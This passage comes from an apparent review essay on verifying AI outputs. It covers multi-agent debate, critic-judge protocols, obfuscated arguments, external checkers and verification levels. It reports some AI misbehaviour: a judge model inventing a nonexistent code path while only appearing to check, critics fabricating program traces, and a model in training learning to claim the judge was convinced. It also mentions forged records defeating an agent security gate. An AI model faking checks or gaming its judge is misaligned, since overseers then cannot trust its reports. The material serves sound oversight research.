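so debate helps if the agent's assessment favours the right answer more than its existing belief does. The gain shrinks with each round because the total in the denominator grows. The agents' answers also become more alike, which leaves the final vote with fewer effective votes. Together these effects could explain why debates often peak early and then get worse.

Liu and colleagues trained models to make better assessments. A model solved each math problem eight times, and software compared the answers with a key. The model then read two of its own solutions, usually ones that disagreed, and solved the problem again. It received a reward if the new answer matched the key. In the more successful version, the two solutions gave the model's two most common answers and were shown in random order so that it couldn't learn to pick the first.

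On four sets of math problems, five copies of Qwen3-8B given ordinary training on the same problems averaged 54.2% with a vote and 53.6% after one round of debate. After the debate training, they averaged 56.7% with a vote and 61.6% after debate. This is good evidence that exchanging answers can help, but debate used ten responses and the vote used only five. A vote among 32 answers (four on one of the sets) reached 65.0%, so a vote among ten, which would be a fairer comparison, would presumably score somewhere in between.

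The improvement also came from an outside check. The model learned to judge arguments because software marked final answers as right or wrong thousands of times. Such a check is easy to set up for competition math, but much harder for judging whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data.

### Confidence and a more varied start

Agents could also give more weight to more confident answers. Suppose right answers have an average confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5. Three right answers and two wrong ones then add 2.4 and 1.0 to the counts of 3 and 2, and belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.64. If the confidence levels are swapped, it falls to 0.56. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

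Models often express high confidence when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, again with answer keys, to give accurate confidence scores and to use those of their peers. They also made the debate's starting answers more varied by sampling ten instead of five and keeping a set of five with as many distinct answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right from 79.2% to 91.0%. One right answer can't win the vote if the other four agree on a wrong one, but the other models might switch to it during the debate.

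With both changes, debate beat the plain vote on all eight test sets for both models. For Qwen, the gain ranged from 0.5 points on the full MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 7.1 points on its formal logic questions. But the voting models had apparently not received the extra training, so these gains combine the effects of training and debate. A better comparison is with debating models that Zhu and colleagues trained only to reach the right answer, starting from the same varied set. Adding confidence improved 15 of the 16 results, by 1.6 points on average.

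Choosing answers for variety alone was less reliable. It helped on most of Qwen's test sets but scored 74.3% on the full MMLU, against 76.4% for the vote. This is unsurprising, because if nine of ten sampled answers agree, the tenth is probably wrong, and choosing for variety always includes it in the debate. Across 26,624 ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

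### Right answers that the vote misses

A debate can beat the vote that preceded it in only two ways: by recovering a right answer held by a minority, or by producing one that nobody had. Against this, it can spoil a right majority. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, write the gain as

$$G = HR + MI - VL$$

$H$ is the share of questions on which the initial vote is wrong but some agent is right, and $R$ is the fraction of those that the debate corrects. $M$ is the share on which no agent is right at first, and $I$ is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. $V$ is the share on which the initial vote is right, and $L$ is the fraction of those that the debate makes wrong.

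In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. The first vote was right on 217, and at least one agent was right on 252, so debate could have recovered 35 questions that the vote got wrong. After five rounds, the final answer was right on 229, a net gain of 12. But the number of questions on which at least one agent was right had fallen from 252 to 229. The agents had converged, and most of the right answers that the majority hadn't adopted had disappeared.

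Zhao and colleagues also compared debate with a vote among 20 answers, to keep computation similar. With unaltered Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% across eight test sets and the vote averaged 71.6%. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead is 0.8 points. The other model, OLMo3-7B, gained about two points from debate across all eight sets.

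In Zhao and colleagues' own designs, a model considers the vote, judges the candidates and gives the final answer. They call this readout "verification-aware", but the model only reads the arguments, and nothing outside the system checks them. When the model judged the agents' first answers, accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5%. When it judged their answers after debate, accuracy was 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three. The exchange itself therefore seems to have added about two points, though it required more computation.

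### Debating only when a model is unsure

If debate can make right answers wrong, it makes sense to use it only where an answer is likely to be wrong. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) have one model answer first, then measure its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer. If the uncertainty is high enough, the model consults other models one at a time and revises its answer. Otherwise, the first answer stands.

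On 500 math problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% with ordinary debate, 86.4% with a vote of seven and 87.2% with this method. The method beat the vote by only four problems, but it used about 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for ordinary debate.

The weakness is that a model can be confidently wrong. In a test that pooled this model with GPT-4.1-mini, answers with the highest confidence were right 85.5% of the time, and a system that debates only doubtful answers would leave most of the errors among them undebated. If a reviewer overlooks a bug and so has no doubts about its verdict, the debate might never start.

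Yoa and colleagues also describe a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which proves that debate can beat the vote if at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' martingale result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two theorems assume different agents. Choi and colleagues' agents count answers, while Hu and colleagues' agents update on how well each response fits each possible explanation, so one good response can outweigh several poor ones. Which theorem applies to a real model depends on how well the model recognises a good response.

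### Can discussion add information?

The sceptics' argument that rearranging opinions adds no evidence applies to debate too. If all the agents read the same submission, discussion shouldn't add any information about whether it is right.

The argument can fail for real models because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they don't draw every conclusion that the text allows. For example, the specification and line 18 contain everything needed to find the shipping bug, but a reviewer may never try the number 50. When another reviewer does, the first gets no new evidence, only a step of reasoning that it missed and can now check for itself.

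It has much more force when the reviewers lack a fact about the world. If a paper cites a trial that never took place and the reviewers can't search for it, their agreement doesn't show that the trial happened. In an intermediate case, one model has information that the others lack. Debate can pass that information on, but the others can't verify it or distinguish it from a false claim stated with confidence.

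Zhao and colleagues tested whether an argument influences agents beyond the answer it states. They took right and wrong arguments from earlier debates, removed the stated answers and matched the arguments for length. In all four combinations of model and test set, agents favoured the right answer more after reading a right argument than after reading a wrong one. This means agents don't only count answers, but it doesn't establish that they can tell good arguments from bad. An agent that followed whatever it had just read would show the same difference. Ruling that out would require evidence that right arguments move agents towards the right answer more than wrong arguments move them away from it.

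The same problem affects a more striking result, in which three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The experimenters knew which answer to support, but nobody in a real debate would. Actual exchanges produced a smaller gain of about two points, which is better evidence because the agents had to sort right arguments from wrong ones themselves.

Debate may not find the answer even when it follows entirely from the text. In arithmetic, the clearest example, debate scored 76% while a vote scored 99%. Discussion can in principle help without adding new information, but a model still has to recognise the missing step when it reads it.

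### Agreement among judges

Nearly all this evidence comes from models answering questions with a known answer, not from models judging other people's work. The main exception is the preference benchmark in Choi and colleagues' experiment, in which agents chose the more helpful and less harmful of two replies and were scored against human choices. With GPT-4, the vote agreed with people 56.1% of the time, compared with 54.6% after three rounds of debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote scored 49.7% and the best debate 54.0%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the agents showed little sound judgment for either method to build on.

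Debate also makes agreement a weaker sign of accuracy. Among the independent judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a split vote was a useful warning that the verdict might be wrong. After a debate, the judges may be unanimous only because the dissenters gave in. On matters of taste, such as an essay's persuasiveness, the dissent may have reflected a real division among readers, which a single agreed score hides. A team that uses debate should therefore keep the first, independent verdicts and send work to a person if those were divided, even when the judges later agree.

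## Debate in which a critic argues before a judge

In critic debate, one model, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. Another, the critic, may attack it, and a separate judge, rather than a vote, decides whether the answer is right. The judge can be a person or a model, and it can be weaker than the debaters. This design has the strongest theory of any multi-model method for reaching a verdict, because it explains how a judge could settle questions that it couldn't answer alone.

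### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so a model gains by exposing its opponent's false statements. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

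Their example of counting prime numbers shows why the claim might hold. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose the proposer says there are seven. The rules require it to split its count between 1–8 and 9–16, where the true counts are 4 and 2. To reach seven it must misstate at least one half, so it says 4 and 3. The critic challenges 9–16. The proposer then says that 9–12 contains two primes and 13–16 contains one, and the critic challenges 9–12, which contains only one. The proposer says there is one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. The critic challenges 9–10, and the proposer, which has to name a prime there, says 9. The judge knows that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules against the proposer.

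Each challenge halves the range, so three were enough here and about 40 would be enough for a trillion numbers. The judge only has to add counts and test a single number. A proposer that starts with the true count can't lose, because all its later counts can be true too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same narrowing in code review. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The proposer defends the function by tracing it. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a library call, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version without understanding the rest of the change. The debate therefore ends in an outside check, which the exchange between critic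 and proposer identified.

### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how far this narrowing could go. They replace the human judge with a fast procedure $H$ that returns yes or no. "Fast" means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, $H$ can answer the problems in a class called P. If a model supplies a solution $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the class grows to NP, which includes large sudoku puzzles (hard to fill in, easy to check). If a critic may then reply with $y$, the proposer wins a question $q$ when

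$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that there is some $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is one of these. The proof takes two sentences, because an existing theorem already expresses every PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this kind, and the debaters simply play the formula out.

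The result assumes that both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computation, and that $H$ makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list many ways practice could differ. If the proposer is much stronger than the critic, it may make false claims that the critic can't refute. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Many questions require weighing several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows one. The verdict also depends heavily on the judge's last step. In the example about primes, a judge who thought 9 was prime would have accepted the wrong total.

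Debaters also can't settle a fact that nobody can observe. Irving and colleagues point out that debating a coin flip is useless if the coin is never revealed, which supports the sceptics' argument that rearranging opinions adds no evidence. In their one experiment, the judge did have some evidence to observe. It was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one of them arguing for the true digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. But these debaters could only choose among real pixels, whereas a model that tells a judge what a program prints can make up the output.

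### When nobody can find the false step

A critic may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit this objection, the obfuscated arguments problem, to work by Barnes in 2020, in which it arose in practice. Their example is a number $x$ that is the product of two enormous primes. The proposer says that $x$ is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of $x$. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that $x$ isn't prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, the critic would have to factor $x$, and no known method does that quickly. It has to guess, and it will probably challenge a true claim and lose. (Here the judge could run the fast test too, but most disputes have no such test.)

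The critic in the 2018 theorem avoids this problem only because it has unlimited computation. A later design, doubly-efficient debate, lets an honest debater win with limited computation, but the debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For a code change, they would have to document why every part works, which undoes most of the work that debate was meant to save.

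In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol, the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The further off the estimates are, the larger the prover's reward.

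Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the whole argument because one of the ten is false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, and the estimate is then off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover with limited extra computation, although the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to stay small. Three of the current authors found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem of the paper's first version.

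The protocol also rejects some sound arguments. It guarantees success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some modest $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. Overturning that conclusion requires reversing the findings of a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. For a ten-step proof, $\rho$ is 10 if a change to any step breaks it. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a debate of depth $d$. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the proof.

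The method therefore works better for conclusions with overlapping support than for those that a single faulty step would invalidate. Code is often of the second kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover defending code should supply enough tests that its case doesn't depend on any one of them. Running those tests is again a check from outside the debate.

### The experiments of 2024

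Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. Most compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues (2024) found debate did better when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Debaters can then quote evidence that the judge lacks, as they revealed pixels in the 2018 experiment. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, and found weak effects or none where the judge could see the whole problem.

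The design of some of these comparisons also favoured debate. The experimenters often told the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A consultant that can choose its own answer is a fairer baseline.

A reviewer of code or a proof can usually see the whole work, so the weaker results are more relevant here. They leave open whether a critic can ever help a judge that already has all the evidence.

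### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues tested this kind of debate. In each of five pairings, two copies of one model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The proposer solved a task. The critic read the solution, chose whether to agree or disagree, and gave reasons. Both debaters could win. After further speeches, the judge marked the solution right or wrong. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

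The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. Hidden tests and hidden output grids determined which solutions were correct.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate. Its F1 is 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

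In the table, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus that of a judge that saw only the solution, calculated from the published rates of right and wrong verdicts. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters, judge | Task | Critic's lead over the lone judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
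|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +19 points | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +16 | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +12 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | −6 | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | +1 | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, the differences could be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than about three to five points.

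Most of the improvement came from fewer false accepts. With the larger Qwen pairing, about 264 of every 1,000 programs were wrong. The judge accepted 160 of those after consultancy and 87 after debate, while false rejects stayed at about 35. Even after debate, about one in nine of the programs the judge accepted was wrong. With Opus, the judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions.

### A tree with three nodes

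One of the programming problems shows how a critic can change a verdict. The task is to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$, or to report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.

The sum of the subtree sizes is at least $2n - 1$. Every node belongs to its own subtree, which contributes $n$ to the sum, and every node except the root also belongs to the root's subtree, which contributes another $n - 1$. A tree with every non-root node directly below the root reaches this minimum. The proposer's program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$, which is too lenient.

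Without a critic, the judge traced the three sample inputs from the problem statement and one case with two nodes, found nothing wrong, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic objected that the true minimum for the sum of subtree sizes was $2n - 1$. The judge derived the bound again and then traced $n = 3$ with $s = 3$. The program accepts this input, because 3 isn't less than 3, and prints a root with two children. The subtree sizes in that tree add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. No three-node tree has a sum of 3, so the program should have rejected the input. The judge changed its verdict to "wrong", which was correct, since the program passes only four of ten hidden tests.

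According to the paper, neither debater had tried that input, so the judge did more than repeat the critic. The judge also had good reason not to take the critic's word, because the critic's written checks included $n = 2$ with $s = 2$, which is also impossible (the minimum is 3), and the critic had marked the program's answer there as correct.

The objection helped because it replaced a broad question, whether the program works, with a narrow one the judge could answer in a few lines. Judges without a critic tended to check what the proposer had already checked. In one puzzle, the judge accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells after confirming the rows the consultant had presented. The puzzle's third example contradicted the consultant's rule, but the judge never compared the two.

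### A correct objection that the judge ignored

In another problem, the program starts with $m = 1$, doubles $m$ until it is at least $n$, and prints $4m$. For $n = 0$ the loop never runs, so the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The critic, from the larger gpt-oss model, pointed to $n = 0$ and gave the right answer, but wrongly said that the program would print 0.

In the $n = 0$ row of its table of checks, the judge wrote that the program had a special case that printed 1. The program has no such line. The judge then dismissed the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

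The critic did its job, and the debate narrowed to a single input, as the theory intends. The theory assumes that the judge will then check that input. Running the program once would have settled the dispute, but the judge only appeared to check, much as Alharbi's reviewers described figures they had never received.

Invented traces also caused errors in the other direction. Critics wrongly objected in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates but in under 2% of the puzzle debates, probably because a false trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that can't run it. In one case, the critic's trace left out a line that lowers a counter, and the critic repeated the trace after the proposer pointed this out. In another, both debaters correctly defended a program, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that the preceding line of code prevented.

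### Checking is easier than solving, but for whom?

Model review rests partly on the premise that checking is often easier than producing. All five debaters were better at checking than at solving. They solved 60% to 74% of their tasks, and as critics they correctly judged 76% to 91% of solutions. But this was also true in the two pairings where debate had no effect, so the gap between checking and solving can't explain why debate works in some pairings and not others.

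The gap doesn't account for the judge's own accuracy. A critic that approved everything would be right as often as the proposer, so the gap only measures how much better the critic does than that. To improve a verdict, the critic must have information that the judge lacks. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic judged about 80% of solutions correctly, while the smaller model judged 83% correctly on its own, so a judge that simply followed this critic would have become less accurate.

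Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold: the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Both conditions are plausible, but in their data the two always held or failed together, so we can't tell whether debate would help if only one held. With only five pairings, general capability could also explain the results, since debate worked for the most capable models. The figures on how often judges checked for themselves come from Claude Opus, which read and labelled the transcripts, and no person verified its labels.

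The gain from debate also depends on how weak the judge is and how it is instructed. When the researchers also used the 122B Qwen model as the judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 after debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate. They had originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which apparently led it to reject good programs when there was no critic. With both the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the gain was only 1.9 points, which could be chance.

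A team that has access to a better judge may therefore get most of the benefit without a critic. The critic matters more when no better judge is available, the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind.

### One critique or several rounds

The critic's opening was enough in these experiments, although the theory relies on a long exchange to narrow the dispute. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, the short version cost about 2 cents per task, compared with 6 for full debate and 3.5 for consultancy. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference in that pairing and made verdicts worse in the smaller Qwen pairing, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

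These problems may have been small enough for one objection to settle. A debate has less to narrow down in a hundred-line program than in the prime counts of a trillion numbers, so the result doesn't refute the theoretical case for longer debates.

Rebuttals may also matter more in training, where the debaters adapt to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued alone learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was convinced. Extra rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. A weakened judge that saw a critique and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge that saw only a critique.

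### Errors that nobody disputes

Some engineers want to use critics to reduce human review. In *AI Agents Trustworthiness Through Adversarial Debate*, Ou (2026) proposes that one agent write the code, another attack it and the first defend it. A person would then inspect only the disputes that remain. Ou argues this is better than a vote because the incentive to disagree makes the agents independent.

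An incentive can make a critic search harder, but it can't help the critic find bugs it is unable to recognise. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics approved between 22% (Gemini) and 53% (gpt-oss) of the wrong solutions, so a person who read only the disputes would never have seen them. These critics were free to agree. A critic rewarded only for objecting might have missed fewer wrong solutions, but it would also have raised more false objections, which take up the attention the scheme is meant to save.

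### Learning that the protocol worked

Nobody could have drawn these conclusions from the transcripts alone. The judge that invented a special case for $n = 0$ wrote as confidently as the one that correctly traced the tree, and only the hidden tests showed which was right. *When does debate help a weak judge* explains that the researchers chose code and puzzles because the answers can be checked. They care more about research proposals and long experiments, which have no answer key, and they don't claim that their results carry over. Even for code, they advise measuring the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate.

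The answer key used to score the verdicts has to be right. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers blame faulty tasks for much of this. One task was to write a program that returns a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the hidden test passed only programs that returned nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the benchmark counted the verdicts as errors. A later audit, done largely by other models, flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. The explanation is convenient for supporters of debate, but anyone can confirm the date example by counting the days.

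An answer key can also be correct but cover too little. The researchers tried debates on mathematics problems with known final answers, and found models reaching the right number through steps that made no sense. A critic that attacked those steps would have been right, but its objection would have counted as a mistake because the key covered only the final answer.

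## Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

In the debate experiments, hidden tests determined which of the judge's verdicts were right. A team that has such tests can run them directly on the work, and may then have little need for a judge. Proofs, measurements, records and human labels can serve the same purpose. But passing any of these checks usually establishes a narrower claim than "this work is right".

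### What a pass certifies

| Anchor | What a pass certifies | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or record look-up | The work has a stated feature, or a record contains a stated entry | The record, or the choice of feature |
| Running the program | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on other inputs, or the expected results |
| Symbolic solver (software that works with formulas exactly) | A formula holds throughout a defined domain, or a list of solutions is complete | The translation of the problem into a formula |
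| Proof checker | A statement follows from stated assumptions | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Physical measurement | An instrument gave a certain reading | The instrument, or the link between the reading and the claim |
| Human label | A person reached a certain judgment | The judgment |

Records are easy to over-interpret. Yin separates evidence that someone authorised an action, that the action took place, and that a claim is true. If an AI assistant pays a supplier, an approval record shows that someone authorised the payment and a bank statement shows that the money left the account, but neither shows that the invoice was correct. Yin also describes a security gate that checks such records before an AI agent may act. In tests with intact records, the gate blocked every unauthorised action, but when 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks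 succeeded.

Recalculation has a similar limit. A short program could divide the running times in one of Alharbi's altered papers and show that the claimed speed-up was false, but it couldn't check whether anyone had measured those times properly. Yin calls a recalculated reference "silver" and an answer already known to be right "gold".

### Yin's levels

Yin's single-author preprint from August 2026 ranks checks by what they can guarantee. The ranking, called Verification Autonomy Levels, depends on where the condition being tested comes from and on whether a pass shows only that the proposed answers are right (correctness) or also that none is missing (completeness).

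| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem or code | The work matches the rule |
| L2 | An objective reference, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are right |
| L3 | A property that a procedure can always decide | No answer is missing, for that property |
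| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | Any property at all | Impossible |

L5 is impossible partly because of Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property.

A higher level doesn't mean greater accuracy, as Yin acknowledges. In one test, an LLM diagnosed fictional patients, and a hand-written rule flagged confident diagnoses that lacked enough evidence. The rule caught all three failures, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin then replaced the rule with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. This raised the check to L3, but it flagged the same three cases. The check guarantees only that the score is calculated correctly, not that the patient has appendicitis.

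The most questionable part of the ranking is that it puts a check by a second model at L0, alongside a model's assurance about its own work, because Yin doesn't count another LLM's answer as independent. This is reasonable as a statement about guarantees, but a second model can still catch errors that the first missed. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 29 planted errors that a fresh Claude session had missed, which couldn't have happened if the two models' errors came from exactly the same source. Even if GPT-5.4 was simply the better reviewer, it supplied evidence that the first review lacked.

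Yin's own tests also include L0 checks that worked. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source tool from Nvidia, uses LLMs to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In 30 runs of each attack, the input check blocked every attempt. Yin writes that such checks can work but guarantee nothing, which seems right. However, the claim that they blocked every attack goes too far, because the output check blocked none. A second model's verdict is better described as evidence whose strength is unknown until someone measures it.

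The levels still need testing. When separate LLM sessions classified about 50 checking schemes, their agreement with each other beyond chance was between 0.77 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55. No independent person has tried the classification yet.

### Propose and check

A model can be useful even when nobody trusts its answers. In the propose-and-check pattern, the model suggests an answer and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. A checker is sound if it accepts only answers that meet the specification:

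$$\text{accept}(x) \Rightarrow S(x)$$

Here $S(x)$ means that answer $x$ meets the specification. The formula doesn't depend on where $x$ came from, so the guarantee is the same whether the proposer is an excellent model, a poor one or a random number generator.

A fallible reviewer can't guarantee that every answer it accepts is correct. Suppose a generator is right in only 10 of 1,000 attempts. A sound checker would pass at most those ten. A reviewer that catches 80% of wrong answers would pass 198 of the 990 wrong ones. If it also passed all ten correct ones, about 95% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Even if it caught 99% of wrong answers, about half of those it accepted would be wrong. Retrying until an answer passes only takes more time with a sound checker, but it gives a fallible reviewer more chances to accept an error.

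Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, apply the pattern to loops in computer programs. To prove something about a loop that may run any number of times, a verifier needs an invariant, which is a statement that stays true on every pass. Take a loop that starts with $i = 0$ and $s = 0$. While $i < n$, it adds 2 to $s$ and 1 to $i$. The goal is to prove that $s = 2n$ at the end, for any whole number $n \geq 0$. A model might propose "$s = 2i$ and $i \leq n$", and the checker tests three conditions:

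1. The statement is true at the start, where $0 = 2 \times 0$ and $0 \leq n$.
2. Each pass preserves it. The new values are $s + 2 = 2(i + 1)$ and $i + 1$, which can't exceed $n$ because $i$ was below $n$.
3. It implies the goal when the loop stops. At that point $i$ is at least $n$ and also at most $n$, so $i = n$ and $s = 2n$.

If the model had proposed only "$s = 2i$", the checker would have rejected it. The third condition fails because the statement, though true, is too weak to prove the goal.

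In Pirzada and colleagues' system, an existing verification tool called ESBMC checks every proposal. If no proposal succeeds within the budget, the system returns "unknown". The strongest of their five models solved 431 of 499 problems. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 307, or 342 when the system also gave it facts that ESBMC had already proved. Accepted proofs carry the same guarantee whichever model proposed them, provided that ESBMC is sound.

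### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turns this pattern into a general design. An LLM proposes a plan, and critics examine it. Hard critics check requirements with definite answers, such as whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics, which may be LLMs, assess qualities such as style. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

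The main test used Blocks World, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. A program called VAL checked each plan against a formal description of the permitted moves. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82% on Blocks World and 70% on Logistics, another standard planning problem. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions in Blocks World, the rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. The plans that passed were still correct according to the formal description VAL used.

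An LLM can help write the description that VAL uses, and an expert corrects and approves it once for each domain. Automated critics then check every plan without further human help. This saves a lot of work if thousands of plans follow the same rules. It saves much less when each job needs a new specification, as many code changes do, because checking the specification may take as long as reviewing the code.

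Kambhampati and colleagues' further claim, that LLMs can't plan or check plans on their own, is now too broad. Their evidence came from GPT-4 and other models of that period. In one experiment, GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them. The newer models in Stav and colleagues' tests corrected many of their own errors on problems with easily checked answers. The case for outside critics doesn't depend on the broad claim, because a sound checker gives the same guarantee however strong the model is, although a stronger model will leave it fewer errors to catch.

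### Will the loop ever finish?

A guarantee about accepted answers is of little use if the system never accepts one. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model a process with four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding invariants and completing the proof. Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, independently of earlier attempts. A stage then takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so all four take

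$$\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} = \frac{4}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, the average is 20 attempts. As long as $\delta$ stays above zero, the process eventually finishes with probability 1.

The researchers report that over 90,000 trials matched this formula, but these were simulations that drew the number of attempts from the distribution the formula assumes, so they couldn't have shown whether real models behave that way. If the model never recognises a bug in a program, $\delta$ is zero for that problem however long the loop runs.

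The planning results suggest that GPT-4 had almost no chance of solving some problems, even with repeated attempts. In a separate test, it solved 34% of Blocks World problems at the first attempt when its prompt contained one example. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of them, but the reported figure was 82%. Even with a perfect checker, a team therefore needs a limit on attempts and a way to report that a problem is unsolved.

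### A checker that a model wrote

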